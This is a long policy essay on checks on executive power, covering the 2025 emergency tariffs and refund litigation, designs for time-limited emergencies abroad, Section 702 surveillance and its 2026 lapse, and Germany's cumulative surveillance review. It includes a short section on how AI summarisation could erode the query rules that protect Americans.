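Nearly all the declarations on the Brennan Center's list involve the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the president block foreign property and "regulate" imports to meet an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Presidents had used it for sanctions for nearly fifty years, but none had used it for tariffs until Trump did in February 2025. He cited two threats, illegal drugs and persistent trade deficits. The tariffs began at 25 per cent on most Canadian and Mexican goods and 10 per cent on most Chinese goods (Brantingham, Blodger and colleagues, 2026, *The Supreme Court Update*). In April he added at least 10 per cent on imports from all trading partners.

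Importers sued, and the Court of International Trade, a federal court that specializes in customs disputes, ruled against the tariffs in May 2025. An appeals court agreed in August, but importers kept paying while the government appealed. The Supreme Court heard the case, *Learning Resources v. Trump*, on 5 November 2025 and ruled six to three on 20 February 2026 that the 1977 Act does not authorize any tariffs.

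The majority distinguished a power to regulate imports from a power to tax them, which the Constitution gives to Congress. Its members disagreed about the reasoning. Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett relied heavily on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear language from Congress before finding that it has delegated a power of great economic and political importance. Justices Sotomayor, Kagan and Jackson thought the ordinary meaning of the statute was enough to decide the case, as the law firm Foley's *What Every Multinational Should Know About…Managing The Aftermath* sets out. The government had argued that the doctrine should not apply to emergencies. Roberts replied that courts should be sceptical when a president relies on an alleged emergency to take over powers reserved for Congress, according to SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs*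 (2026).

The decision concerned what the statute permits and left open whether a decades-old trade deficit was an emergency. Trump ended the tariffs that day, but in March he renewed the trade-deficit emergency for another year.

He also replaced the tariffs within hours, using section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974 to impose a 10 per cent charge on imports worldwide. Section 122 permits temporary import charges to deal with a "balance-of-payments" deficit. On 7 May a divided trade court held that the deficits he cited were not the kind Congress had meant. The appeals court suspended that judgment while it considered the case, so the charge stayed in force until July, when it reached section 122's 150-day limit. Mondaq's *Tariff Recovery Litigation* reports that the administration then used section 301 of the same Act to impose tariffs on imports from 60 economies after findings about their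 handling of forced labour. Importers have challenged those tariffs too.

The section 122 tariff ended on its expiry date, while the lawsuit against it was still undecided. Neither the expiry date nor the February ruling could prevent a new tariff under another statute. But section 301 requires the government to investigate and make findings first, whereas the power Trump had claimed under the 1977 Act had no rate ceiling and no end date. The litigation pushed him towards powers with more conditions, which is a gain even if importers noticed little difference.

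### Getting the money back

The tariff payers were about as well placed to sue as any plaintiffs could be. They had receipts and lawyers, and each could show an exact loss, so standing was no obstacle. Money is also easier to return than privacy is to restore. Even so, the Supreme Court did not address refunds and sent the case back to the trade court.

On 4 March 2026 that court ordered customs to begin refunding every importer automatically. One difficulty was liquidation, the final calculation of the duty on a shipment. *IEEPA Tariff Refunds* (Arandia, 2026) puts this at around 314 days after the goods enter, and the result normally becomes final 180 days later. These periods kept running during the litigation, so by the time the importers won, some shipments were passing the point at which an ordinary refund was possible. The government maintained that it could not reopen final liquidations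 without a court order.

In July the trade court issued that order for the plaintiffs in about 3,700 pending cases, and the third phase of refunds, which covers their final entries, opened on 6 October. Customs cleared nearly 16 million more imports in just over two weeks (Law360, *CBP Clears Nearly 16M Imports In 3rd Tariff Refund Phase*). Importers who had not sued were in a weaker position. The government says it will obey orders in individual cases but is appealing against blanket relief (National Law Review, *IEEPA Refund Litigation Continues as Importers Consider Individual CIT Filings*). On 8 October the trade court let the importers who had not sued proceed as a class, and in November their lawyers asked it to order automatic repayment (Rogelberg, 2026, *Despite Trump administration's efforts to limit tariff refunds*).

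CBS News' *How consumers can get a refund for Trump tariffs struck down* reports that the government had returned more than $100 billion by August, out of a total that Rogelberg puts at $166 billion. Repaying perhaps three-fifths of the money within six months of the ruling is impressive for mass litigation. But the refunds go first to whoever paid customs, though some companies have passed money on to their customers. Shoppers who paid higher prices usually have no claim of their own against the government, and neither do firms that lost business because their suppliers charged more.

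A tariff is therefore close to the best case for enforcing a structural limit after it has been broken. The plaintiffs had money at stake, the case reached the Supreme Court within a year, and the government obeyed the ruling. Even so, the government collected an unauthorized tax for about a year and is still arguing over who must sue to get a refund. Emergency actions that leave no record of payments would be much harder to reverse.

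### Making the government win the vote

The president's veto protects an emergency from being ended, so one remedy is to require Congress to approve its continuation. The House Transportation Committee's *ANS to H.R. 3988* (2024), a bill considered in committee that year, would have allowed renewal only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it, but it did not become law. EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the legal scholars Ilya Somin and Joshua Braver proposed short expiry periods with congressional approval and closer review by judges. Under a rule requiring congressional approval, the border emergency would have needed 51 senators to survive, and only 41 supported it.

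Under such a rule, Congress would have to find time for more than forty renewals, most of them uncontroversial, and would probably bundle them into a single vote without examining each one. A dispute over another issue might instead cause sanctions that nearly every member supports to lapse.

Other constitutions have tried several versions.

| Design | How long it lasts at first | What it takes to continue or end it |
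|---|---|---|
| United States since 1985 | One year | The president renews it by notice; ending it over a veto takes two-thirds of both houses |
| South Africa, section 37 | 21 days | A majority of the National Assembly for the first extension, 60 per cent for each later one |
| Hungary since November 2022 | 30 days | Two-thirds of the members of parliament present |
| South Korea, martial law | No fixed term | A majority of all members can order the president to lift it |
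| Ackerman's proposal | A week or two | A majority, then 60, 70 and 80 per cent |

South Africa's 1996 constitution, written after a government had ruled under repeated states of emergency in the 1980s, sets some of the strictest limits on emergency powers. Each extension of a state of emergency lasts at most three months and requires a public debate, and the courts may decide whether the declaration itself is valid. When Covid-19 arrived in March 2020, the government instead declared a national state of disaster under an ordinary statute of 2002. A minister could extend it a month at a time without a vote, and it lasted just over two years. Under section 37 of the constitution, a second extension of a state of emergency would have needed the support of 60 per cent of members. The governing party held 230 of the 400 seats, so it would have needed opposition votes.

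Section 37 allows a government to suspend some rights, but the disaster statute does not, so South Africans could still challenge the lockdown rules in court on ordinary grounds. They lost a timed vote in parliament but kept their full rights, so it would be too simple to call the use of the statute an evasion. Still, section 37's strict procedure did little to restrain the government, because it could use an easier power, much as Congress could use its taxing power in *NFIB*.

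The American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman took the South African idea further in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), written in response to the attacks of September 2001. Under his proposal, the executive could act alone for a week or two while the legislature met. A simple majority could then continue the emergency for about two months. Extending it would take 60 per cent for the next two months, 70 per cent for the two after that, and 80 per cent from then on. Ackerman reasoned that the first vote is a poor check because frightened legislators will approve almost anything in the first week, and that doubts grow as the danger recedes. By the fourth vote, a little over a fifth of the legislature could end the emergency, so a president who knows this will be careful from the start not to alienate everyone outside his own party.

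The obvious danger is a lasting threat, such as a long war, during which support for emergency powers could easily fall below the required 80 per cent. Legislators could then pass the same powers as ordinary permanent law by a simple majority, which would be worse than the state of emergency it replaced. Ackerman thought legislatures already usually responded to attacks by passing permanent laws in a panic, and he offered temporary powers as a substitute. It is uncertain whether legislators would accept temporary powers instead of permanent laws or pass both. No country has adopted his full scale of rising majorities.

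Hungary shows why he wanted the threshold to rise. Its government declared a "state of danger" in March 2020, and parliament at first let the emergency decrees run with no end date. That emergency ended in June 2020, but a second began in November. In May 2022 parliament amended the constitution to also allow a state of danger over a war in a neighbouring country, and the government declared one over Ukraine the same day. It used the resulting decrees for matters far removed from the war, such as windfall taxes on banks. Since November 2022 every extension has needed the votes of two-thirds of the members present, but Viktor Orbán's coalition had won 135 of the 199 seats, two more than two-thirds, so it could renew the emergency about every six months without other parties' votes. Parliament's late-2025 extension ran until May 2026, which left any further extension to the parliament elected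 that April.

On Ackerman's scale, the third extension would have needed 140 votes, five more than the coalition had. A small opposition party might have supplied those five. The next step, at 80 per cent, would have required 160 votes.

South Korea's constitution sets no expiry date for martial law, but Article 77 obliges the president to lift it if a majority of all members of the National Assembly demand it. This low threshold was met within hours when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024. His military commander banned all political activity, including the Assembly's, and troops went to the building. Some members climbed the fence to get in. By about 1 a.m., 190 of the 300 members were present, and all of them, including 18 from Yoon's own party, voted to end martial law. Yoon agreed to lift it before dawn.

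This is nearly the power that the US Congress gave itself in 1976 and lost in *Chadha*. It survives in South Korea because the constitution contains it, so no court can find that it conflicts with the constitution's rules for making statutes. Using it also depended on legislators reaching the chamber, and if the soldiers had sealed the building an hour earlier, a majority might have been unable to vote. The power suited a sudden, total step that everyone could see, but the same majority might never have met to consider the twelfth extension of a minor decree.

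### Evidence from many countries

The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt note in *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022) that nine out of ten constitutions now contain emergency provisions. They scored these provisions by how easily a government can declare an emergency and by what powers it gains, such as censoring the press or suspending rights. They then compared what happened after natural disasters of similar severity. This is a fairer test than comparing emergencies that governments chose to declare, because a constitution does not affect whether an earthquake happens.

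Bjørnskov and Voigt found that the more advantages a constitution gave the executive in an emergency, the more people died in disasters of a given severity. They had not expected this, since fewer people should die if extra power helps governments cope. They thought the most likely explanation was that some governments use disasters as a pretext for enlarging their power. Basic rights also suffered more afterwards where an emergency was easier to declare.

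The second finding is easier to believe than the first. Countries whose constitutions favour the executive may also have worse hospitals or more corrupt building inspectors, and statistical controls can miss these differences. Death counts also can't show whether a government used an emergency as a pretext, because they don't reveal its motives. The study is evidence against the assumption that limits on emergency power lead to more deaths, but it is weaker evidence that those limits prevent deaths.

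*The Bound Executive* (2021), by Tom Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg, surveyed the legal basis for governments' early responses to Covid-19 around the world and whether other institutions checked them. Many governments, including South Africa's, relied on ordinary health or disaster statutes. Ginsburg and Versteeg found that in most countries, courts, legislatures or regional governments played a real part in constraining the national executive. In April 2020, for example, Israel's Supreme Court ruled that the government could not go on using the domestic security service to track infected people's phones unless parliament passed a law allowing it. Parliament later passed one, and the tracking continued with the legislative approval it had lacked.

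A pandemic may be an unusually favourable case for checks on emergency powers. Infection figures were public, so judges and regional officials could read them as well as ministers could. After a terrorist attack, the executive often has the important information and can refuse to share it. A survey of who intervened also does not measure how much each intervention changed.

### Does politics do the work instead?

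Ginsburg and Versteeg were arguing against Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors who think it is misguided to try to bind executives by law in a crisis. Posner and Vermeule's *The Executive Unbound* (2010) argues that legislatures and courts act too slowly and know too little to control a modern executive, so they defer to it when it matters. In their view, statutes like the National Emergencies Act do not limit presidents in practice, but elections and public opinion do. A president who wants cooperation has to earn trust, perhaps by appointing opponents to senior posts or inviting independent review.

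Much of the American record supports them. Congress did not hold the six-monthly reviews, and its 2019 resolutions to end the border emergency failed. That emergency ended because the president who declared it lost an election, and he declared it again after winning in 2024.

Richard Pildes, in *Law and the President* (2012), replied that they draw too sharp a line between law and politics. An accusation of illegality damages a president politically, because allies, officials and voters treat it as evidence about whether the president can be trusted. In *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)* (2012), Aziz Huq made the related argument that political opposition often works through legal institutions. The members who climbed the fence in Seoul were engaged in politics, but article 77 set the number of votes they needed and made clear to the soldiers and Yoon's cabinet what those votes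 meant.

The tariff case is hard to explain if law does not constrain presidents at all. Trump had made tariffs central to his presidency, yet he stopped collecting these on the day he lost the case, and the government has since repaid more than $100 billion. Posner and Vermeule could answer that he gave up little by obeying, because he could get much the same result under other statutes. That explains the new tariffs better than it explains the refunds. Their argument from speed also doesn't apply very well to a trade deficit. Courts and legislators may be too slow for the first days after an attack, but they have had since 2001 to consider the emergency that followed the September 11 attacks.

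Political control also depends on voters noticing the emergency. South Koreans noticed martial law at once, but few Americans could name five of the emergencies now in force. Trump renewed one over the western Balkans in June 2026, 25 years after Bush declared it, and a president faces no electoral risk from such a renewal.

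## Foreign intelligence surveillance under Section 702

Unlike the list of national emergencies in force, the list of people whom American intelligence agencies monitor is secret, so voters cannot judge the agencies' choices and the people affected rarely know they have anything to object to. Congress has tried to control this power in advance through a secret court and a series of expiry dates. People can also sue if they can find out enough about the surveillance to do so.

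### What the law permits

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) set up a court of federal judges that meets in secret. For ordinary FISA surveillance, the government must show this court that each target is probably a foreign power or its agent. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, dropped that step for foreigners outside the United States. Once a year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence send the court a certification that sets out the kinds of intelligence they want, such as information on terrorism or foreign governments, and the rules the agencies will follow. If the court approves, the agencies choose the targets themselves and can order American communications companies to hand over the targets' messages.

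The court therefore approves the rules but not the individual targets, which allows surveillance on a much larger scale. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) reported 606 targets under individual FISA orders in 2025 and an estimated 349,823 under section 702 (*Annual Statistical Transparency Report*, 2026). The section 702 figure was 268,590 in 2023 and has risen every year since ODNI began publishing it, except 2020.

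Section 702 forbids agencies to target Americans, but agencies can still collect messages Americans send to people who are targets. If an engineer in Ohio emails a supplier in Istanbul whom the National Security Agency (NSA) has targeted, the agency collects her email without a warrant. Officials call this incidental collection. A "US person query" is a later search of the stored messages for a particular American, by name, phone number or email address. US persons also include permanent residents and American companies.

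ODNI stresses that a query collects nothing new, because the government already holds the data. Opponents want a warrant requirement because a query lets the FBI read an American's messages without a judge's approval, which the FBI would need to get them directly from her email provider.

### Sixteen years of lawsuits

Amnesty International and a group of lawyers, journalists and campaigners sued on the day in July 2008 that Section 702 became law. They spoke regularly with people abroad who were likely targets, and some had begun flying out to meet these contacts because they no longer trusted email. In February 2013, the Supreme Court ruled five to four in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* that they lacked standing.

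Justice Alito's majority opinion listed five things that would all have to happen before the plaintiffs suffered any harm. The government would have to target one of their contacts, choose section 702 over its other powers, get the secret court's approval, succeed in intercepting messages, and pick up one that a plaintiff had sent or received. The plaintiffs could not prove that all this would happen because the targets are secret. Alito added that they could not create standing by paying for flights to avoid a harm that was not "certainly impending".

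Justice Alito thought that criminal defendants could challenge the surveillance, because the government had to notify anyone it prosecuted using section 702 evidence. The government's lawyers had assured the Court of this. Later in 2013 it emerged that prosecutors had never told any defendant that evidence came from section 702, because the Justice Department had read its duty to notify very narrowly. The department changed its practice and gave the first notice that October, five years after the law took effect. Notices are still rare. By ODNI's count, the government gave notice in two criminal cases in 2024 and six in 2025 that it intended to use certain FISA information.

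Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, sued the NSA in 2015 over the interception of traffic on the cables that carry the internet. To show that its own communications had been intercepted, it argued that its users and servers exchanged more than a trillion international messages a year, so the agency must have copied some of them. A federal appeals court let the case proceed in 2017. The government then invoked the state secrets privilege, which protects evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. In 2021 the appeals court dismissed the case because the government could not defend itself without revealing secrets. The Supreme Court declined to hear it in February 2023, so the case ended without a ruling on whether the interception was lawful.

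The question of queries reached a court in the case of Agron Hasbajrami, a Brooklyn resident. The FBI arrested him in 2011 as he tried to fly out to join a militant group. He pleaded guilty to a terrorism charge in 2012 without knowing that some of the evidence came from section 702. The government told him in 2014, when he was in prison. In December 2019 an appeals court upheld the collection of his messages but ruled that the Fourth Amendment applied separately to later searches of them. It sent the case back so that the trial court could find out what searches the FBI had made.

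In January 2025, more than sixteen years after Congress enacted section 702, the trial court released a ruling that the FBI had violated the Constitution by searching for Hasbajrami's messages without a warrant. Like Chatrie, Hasbajrami won the constitutional argument, but the judge still allowed the evidence. Her ruling also does not bind other courts, so the FBI could keep searching for other people's messages without a warrant.

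### What the secret court sees

The FISA court knows far more than any of these plaintiffs did. Agencies must report every rule violation they identify to the court, which can restrict or end the surveillance. According to ODNI, the court refused a new certification for intelligence on drug trafficking in February 2025. It wanted the NSA and the CIA to state in their procedures that they would keep information about Americans only when necessary. The agencies made that change, which no ordinary plaintiff could have won before the surveillance began, and the court approved the certification in April.

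But the court usually hears only the government's side, and it has kept approving the program despite serious breaches. *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, a newsletter article by Locke Step in favour of a warrant requirement, cites an April 2022 opinion in which the court counted more than 278,000 improper FBI searches. They included searches for people arrested during the George Floyd protests and for 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign.

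The reported number of FBI searches for Americans has since fallen sharply, partly because the FBI changed how it counts them.

| Twelve months to November | Searches, by the older count | Different search terms, by the newer count |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 1.3 million | – |
| 2021 | up to 3,394,053 | – |
| 2022 | about 204,000 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | – | 57,094 |
| 2024 | – | 5,518 |
| 2025 | – | 7,413 |

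The older figures come from ODNI's earlier reports. Fox News (2023) reported the total for 2022 and the FBI's statement that it was about 85 per cent below 2020, which implies roughly 1.3 million searches in 2020. About 1.9 million of the searches in 2021 came from one investigation into foreign hackers, in which the FBI was looking for possible victims, as Gephardt Daily reported at the time. That makes the 2021 peak less alarming than it looks. The newer series, in the official sheet *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), counts each search term once however often agents use it. This change alone cut the 2022 total by about two-fifths.

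Even allowing for this, the number of different search terms fell by 94 per cent between 2022 and 2025. FBI agents must now choose to include section 702 data in a search, where it was previously included by default, and they must write down a reason and get approval. ODNI describes the rise in 2025 as slight, although it was 34 per cent.

The count can still be too high or too low. When agents run a batch of searches together and one term relates to an American, the FBI counts every search in the batch as a US person query. Other searches may never be counted. *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a critical commentary in Homeland Security Newswire, cites press reports of an unpublished FISA court ruling on filtering tools. Staff had apparently used these tools to narrow a broad search down to particular Americans without logging this as a query.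 The Justice Department's audits also miss unlogged searches. Without the ruling, outsiders cannot tell how large this gap was.

### Renewals that limited and expanded the power

Section 702 has always had an expiry date. In December 2012 Congress renewed the law for five years, after the Senate rejected every proposed amendment, including one to obtain an estimate of how many Americans' messages the agencies had collected. Most members knew little about how the agencies were using the law, since Edward Snowden's disclosures came six months later.

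In January 2018 Congress renewed Section 702 for six more years and added a small safeguard, which required the FBI to get a court order before reading the results of certain searches in ordinary criminal investigations. EPIC reported in 2023 that the bureau had never complied with that requirement. The safeguard was designed to work in advance, but it depended on the FBI to recognize when it applied.

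Congress came closer to adopting a broad warrant requirement when it renewed section 702 in April 2024. An amendment to add one failed in the House on a 212 to 212 tie. Congress extended section 702 for only two years, wrote several of the FBI's internal rules into law, and banned most searches made solely to find evidence of a crime.

The same law also expanded the power by adding international drug trafficking to the definition of foreign intelligence and widening the list of companies the government can compel to help. The list had covered communications providers such as phone and email companies. In 2022 the FISA court ruled that a company, reportedly the operator of a data centre, fell outside the definition, and its appeals court agreed the next year. Congress responded by including any service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used" to transmit or store communications.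 Hotels, homes, community facilities and restaurants are exempt. A landlord who lets offices to businesses is not obviously exempt, although the government said it wanted the change for a narrow purpose.

Congress had to reconsider section 702 because it was due to expire, but the renewal bill also gave supporters of the power a way to expand it. Legislators who wanted the bill's new limits on the FBI also had to vote for its wider definition.

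An expiry date can also remove a power, as it did with Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the basis for the bulk collection of telephone records that Congress ended in 2015. The NSA could still request records of calls linked to a suspect, but it gave up that program in 2019, after spending about $100 million over four years and getting only one significant investigation from it. When Section 215 came up for renewal in March 2020, the House and Senate passed different versions and President Trump threatened a veto. The power lapsed, and Congress has not restored it.

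Investigators could still use section 215 in cases that had begun before the lapse, and an older, narrower power to demand business records survived. ODNI reports that the number of identifiers, such as account names, in data collected under business-records orders rose from 63,260 in 2024 to 268,369 in 2025. Even so, the lapse ended a broad power that Congress had repeatedly extended for nearly two decades. Congress probably found it easier to let the power expire because the agencies had already abandoned its main use.

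### The lapse of 2026

Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026. The House rejected an 18-month renewal without changes and a five-year renewal with some changes. On 17 April, Congress extended the deadline to the end of the month, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities* (2026). On 29 April, the House voted 235 to 191 for a bill to renew the law until 2029. The bill required FBI lawyers to approve searches for Americans and added monthly reviews and criminal penalties, but it did not require a warrant. It also included an unrelated ban on the Federal Reserve issuing a digital currency.

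Another short extension moved the expiry date to 12 June. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that on 5 June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the House's bill, with seven Republicans joining the Democrats. On 11 June the House rejected a three-week extension by 218 to 198.

Many of those votes had little to do with privacy. Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a housing official with no background in intelligence, to lead ODNI temporarily, and Democrats refused any extension while he remained the choice. According to Locke Step, 19 Republicans also voted no because the bill had no warrant requirement. Because the power had an expiry date, both groups could block it without needing a majority to pass a new law or the votes to override a veto, an advantage Congress lacks under the National Emergencies Act.

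Section 702 expired on 12 June, for the first time since 2008, but the collection continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) points to a clause that keeps existing orders in force until their own expiry dates. The FISA court had approved a one-year certification in March, so the agencies can continue collecting until 17 March 2027.

Some officials worried that companies would stop cooperating. Defense One (2026) also questioned whether the agencies could add new targets. The Congressional Research Service notes that companies keep their protection from lawsuits and that the court can still compel them to comply. In 2008 the court enforced an order this way after a predecessor of Section 702 had expired. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection.

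This grace period weakens the expiry date as a limit, since a vote against renewal takes up to a year to have much effect. It also makes such a vote less dangerous, because legislators can bargain over reforms without cutting off intelligence overnight. Supporters of the program therefore cannot credibly warn that collection will stop as soon as the law expires.

Without a renewal by March, the agencies would generally need an individual order for each target. The court handled 606 such targets in 2025 and could not handle hundreds of thousands. The loss of intelligence could be serious. According to Michigan Public (2026), the government says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on section 702. That figure does not show how much of the material the agencies could get by other means, but they probably could not replace all of it.

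The government might try to avoid the limit instead. Shortly before the lapse, two Republican committee chairmen asked the administration to identify other ways to collect the intelligence and, if necessary, to draft an executive order authorizing it. Section 704, in the same part of FISA, also expired. It had required agencies to get a court order before conducting certain surveillance of Americans overseas, for which the attorney general's approval had been enough before 2008. Orders under section 704 last at most 90 days, so the lapse appears to have removed a protection for Americans well before it stops the collection of foreigners' messages.

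The law was still expired in early December 2026. The attorney general, the director of national intelligence and the head of the CIA had asked Congress to act by 9 December, and some members wanted to add a renewal to the annual defence bill. More than 25 civil liberties groups objected that doing so would prevent a separate vote on warrants, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Democrats will take control of both chambers in January. Senator Ron Wyden, who has sought a warrant requirement for years, said he had never felt so close to real reform, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026).

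A warrant requirement would not guarantee careful surveillance. Its opponents cite the case of Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser whom the FBI monitored under court orders obtained through ordinary FISA. The FBI's applications for those orders contained 17 significant errors and omissions. Locke Step replies that investigators could find those errors only because agents had to make their claims in writing and under oath. That is a good argument for the value of applications as a record, but the judges who approved the surveillance did not catch the errors beforehand.

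### A watchdog without a quorum

Judges and legislators need someone who can examine secret programs and explain whether they work. Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board for this purpose, and its five members can read classified files. In 2014 the board reported that it could find no case in which bulk telephone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation, and Congress ended the bulk program the next year. In 2023 the board found Section 702 valuable, but voted three to two to recommend requiring FISA court approval for searches of Section 702 data for information about Americans.

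In January 2025 Trump dismissed the three members who had formed that majority, all chosen by Democrats. One of them had only days left in her term. The board needs three members for a quorum, and the dismissals left it with one. Its remaining member and staff could still publish some work. ODNI cites a September 2025 board report, which found that intelligence agencies had successfully updated their privacy policies. But when section 702 came up for renewal, the board could no longer take formal decisions as Congress had designed it to.

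Two of the dismissed members, Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc, sued. In May 2025 a federal judge ruled for them, although the statute does not expressly forbid the president to dismiss members without good reason. He reasoned that the board could not oversee the executive independently if the president could dismiss its members at will. An appeals court suspended his order in July, so they remained out of office while the government appealed.

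The Supreme Court took up the wider question in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which concerns Trump's dismissal of Federal Trade Commission member Rebecca Slaughter in March 2025. Her legal case was stronger than the board members' because the commission's statute expressly allows dismissal only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The Court had upheld that protection in 1935. In September 2025 it agreed to reconsider that decision and voted six to three to let Trump keep Slaughter out of office in the meantime. The case put similar protections at risk across many independent agencies.

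Protecting members from dismissal would not have been enough to keep the oversight board working. The board also lacked a quorum for much of 2017 and 2018 because presidents and senators had not filled its seats. A president who dislikes an oversight body can wait for its members' terms to end and nominate nobody. This tactic would be less effective if members could stay until their successors arrived, or if a smaller board could act.

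### If software does the reading

A shortage of staff has also limited surveillance. An agency that collects more messages than its staff can read will leave most of them unread, even if the law allows the agency to read them. Congress never enacted this limit, so it can disappear without a vote. Patel (2026), in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, argues that using large language models, AI systems that can read and summarize text, erodes the rules that protect Americans.

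In an October 2025 lecture, *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein observed that presidents have never been able to enforce every law or supervise every official, because both take too many people. He thinks AI will remove these constraints. He said that 20 people using Project Maven, a military system for analysing images and video, can do work that once took 2,000. The FBI already uses algorithms to assess thousands of calls a day to its tip line.

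If each of the 349,823 targets sent or received 20 messages a day and an analyst could read 500 a day (both message figures are invented for illustration), reading everything would take about 14,000 analysts. A hundredfold reduction like the one Rozenshtein reports for Maven would cut that to about 140. But Maven analysed video, which is a different task from reading messages, and agencies have long used search terms to avoid reading everything.

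These examples show that agencies use AI to sort large amounts of material, but not that a language model reads section 702 messages. Other parts of the lecture are predictions, such as a single system that finds every foreigner who has overstayed a visa and orders enforcement against each one. Rozenshtein says that existing technology could do this, but that is not evidence that anyone plans to do it. He may also underestimate the courts. He used Trump's emergency tariffs as an example of the power that judges usually leave to presidents, and the Supreme Court struck down those tariffs four months later.

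Section 702's rules on US person queries apply when someone searches for an American. If an analyst instead asked an AI model to summarize everything a foreign target had discussed that month, the summary might include what an engineer in Ohio told him. The rules might not cover this, because nobody would have entered her name. The dispute over filtering tools suggests that agencies and judges already disagree about what counts as a query, even for simpler software.

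AI could also make audits cheaper. Justice Department and FBI reviewers already check every logged FBI search for an American, and software could help them look for searches that agents should have logged but didn't. These audits would help only if the rules also covered summaries. Congress could require approval whenever officials seek or receive an identified American's messages, whether they typed a name or a model selected the messages.

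## Courts that weigh surveillance as a whole

The American judges who reviewed section 702 examined one program, usually in response to one person's complaint. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, by contrast, has told officials and legislators to judge a new intrusion together with those already in place. This cumulative review is the strongest reply to the claim that rights cannot check the gradual growth of state power, because each existing intrusion makes the next one harder to justify.

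### One suspect, several agencies

The idea comes from the case of Bernhard Uzun, a member of a small German militant group called the Anti-Imperialist Cell, who carried out four bombings in 1995. The German Federal Constitutional Court's *BVerfG 2 BvR 581/01* (2005) lists the surveillance around him. North Rhine-Westphalia's domestic intelligence service had run long-term video observation since 1993, and Hamburg's had watched his co-defendant's home since 1994. Federal police followed Uzun and hid a radio beacon in the co-defendant's car. Investigators also filmed the entrance to his mother's house, tapped the phones in two homes and a nearby phone box, and opened his post.

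The two men stopped phoning each other, shook off the officers who tailed them and disabled two beacons. In December 1995 the federal prosecutor therefore had a GPS receiver put in the car. The receiver recorded the car's speed and its position to within 50 metres every minute until police arrested Uzun in February 1996.

Uzun objected at his trial that no judge had reviewed the surveillance as a whole. The trial court, which sentenced him to 13 years in prison, answered that each measure was lawful by itself and that combining them did not change the nature of any single intrusion.

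The Constitutional Court rejected his complaint in April 2005, but it agreed that the combination of measures mattered. It held that surveillance complete enough to yield a full profile of someone's personality is always unconstitutional. Since separate covert measures can add up to this, the Court imposed duties on prosecutors. Whoever requests or orders a measure must know about every other measure against the same person, both at the time of the request and when officers carry it out, and the files must record them all. Prosecutors must also use a national register of proceedings so that two offices do not investigate the same person without knowing about each other.

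The Court found the combined surveillance acceptable because the GPS receiver tracked Uzun only when he was in his co-defendant's car, other observation took place mainly at weekends, and investigators had listened to only a limited amount of speech. The European Court of Human Rights, which applies the European Convention on Human Rights in 46 countries, reached the same result in *Case of Uzun v. Germany* (2010). It too asked whether the surveillance had become total, and found that three months of GPS tracking, mostly at weekends, did not amount to total surveillance.

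The German rules require prosecutors to add up the existing intrusions before a new one begins, so they work in advance and do not depend on the suspect knowing about the surveillance. Their weakness is that the prosecutor doing this is often the one who wants the new measure. Uzun had asked for a separate statute on combined surveillance, and the justice ministry had replied that the possible combinations were too varied for a statute to do more than repeat the general rule of proportionality. The Court agreed that no such statute was necessary. Ross (2005), an American law professor, objected that the Court had not explained how agencies with overlapping jurisdictions could avoid multiplying surveillance. Ross also noted that excluding evidence from a trial has no clear effect on surveillance that agencies carry out purely for prevention or intelligence.

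Later judgments filled part of this gap. In *BVerfGE 141, 220* (2016), the German Federal Constitutional Court accepted the federal police's covert counterterrorism powers in principle but found several disproportionate as drafted. It let police conduct brief observations on their own authority, even with a tracking device, but required independent approval for longer ones. Two dissenting judges objected that the majority was drafting the statute itself. A court that adds up intrusions can end up writing detailed rules, which is normally the legislature's job.

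### From one suspect to everyone

In March 2010 the Constitutional Court applied reasoning similar to that of its 2005 judgment, which concerned measures against one person, to laws that affect the whole population. A German statute implementing an EU directive had required telecommunications companies, from January 2008, to keep six months of records showing who contacted whom, when, and, for mobile phones, from roughly where. About 35,000 people complained to the Court, and none had to show that an official had looked at their records.

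The Court acted quickly for constitutional litigation. Ten weeks after the statute took effect, it issued an interim order that restricted police use of the records to serious crimes. In 2010 it struck down the storage rules and ordered companies to delete the records they had kept. The US Congress did not order deletion when it ended the bulk collection of telephone records.

The Court struck down the statute for defects that included weak data security and loose limits on who could use the records. It said that a better-drafted law could require six months' storage, but that the state may not record everything citizens do in exercising their freedom. It treated this limit as part of Germany's constitutional identity, which German governments must also defend in European negotiations. Storing everyone's phone records brings the state much closer to that limit. A legislature that wants to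 collect more data on people under no suspicion must therefore consider all the existing collections and show greater restraint.

In the earlier example with invented numbers, the judge who reviewed each power alone did not have this instruction. It also gives supporters of a new measure a reason to repeal an old one, since repeal makes room for the new measure. Neither a warrant requirement nor an expiry date creates that incentive.

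### An account of all surveillance

In 2010, the German law professor Alexander Roßnagel named the idea *Überwachungsgesamtrechnung*, an overall surveillance account, and derived two tests from the judgment. A new measure must be proportionate by itself, and total surveillance must still be tolerable once the measure is added. Legislators cannot apply the second test without some record of the total. *Einführung einer Überwachungsgesamtrechnung* (Roßnagel et al., 2022) discusses how Germany might introduce such a record.

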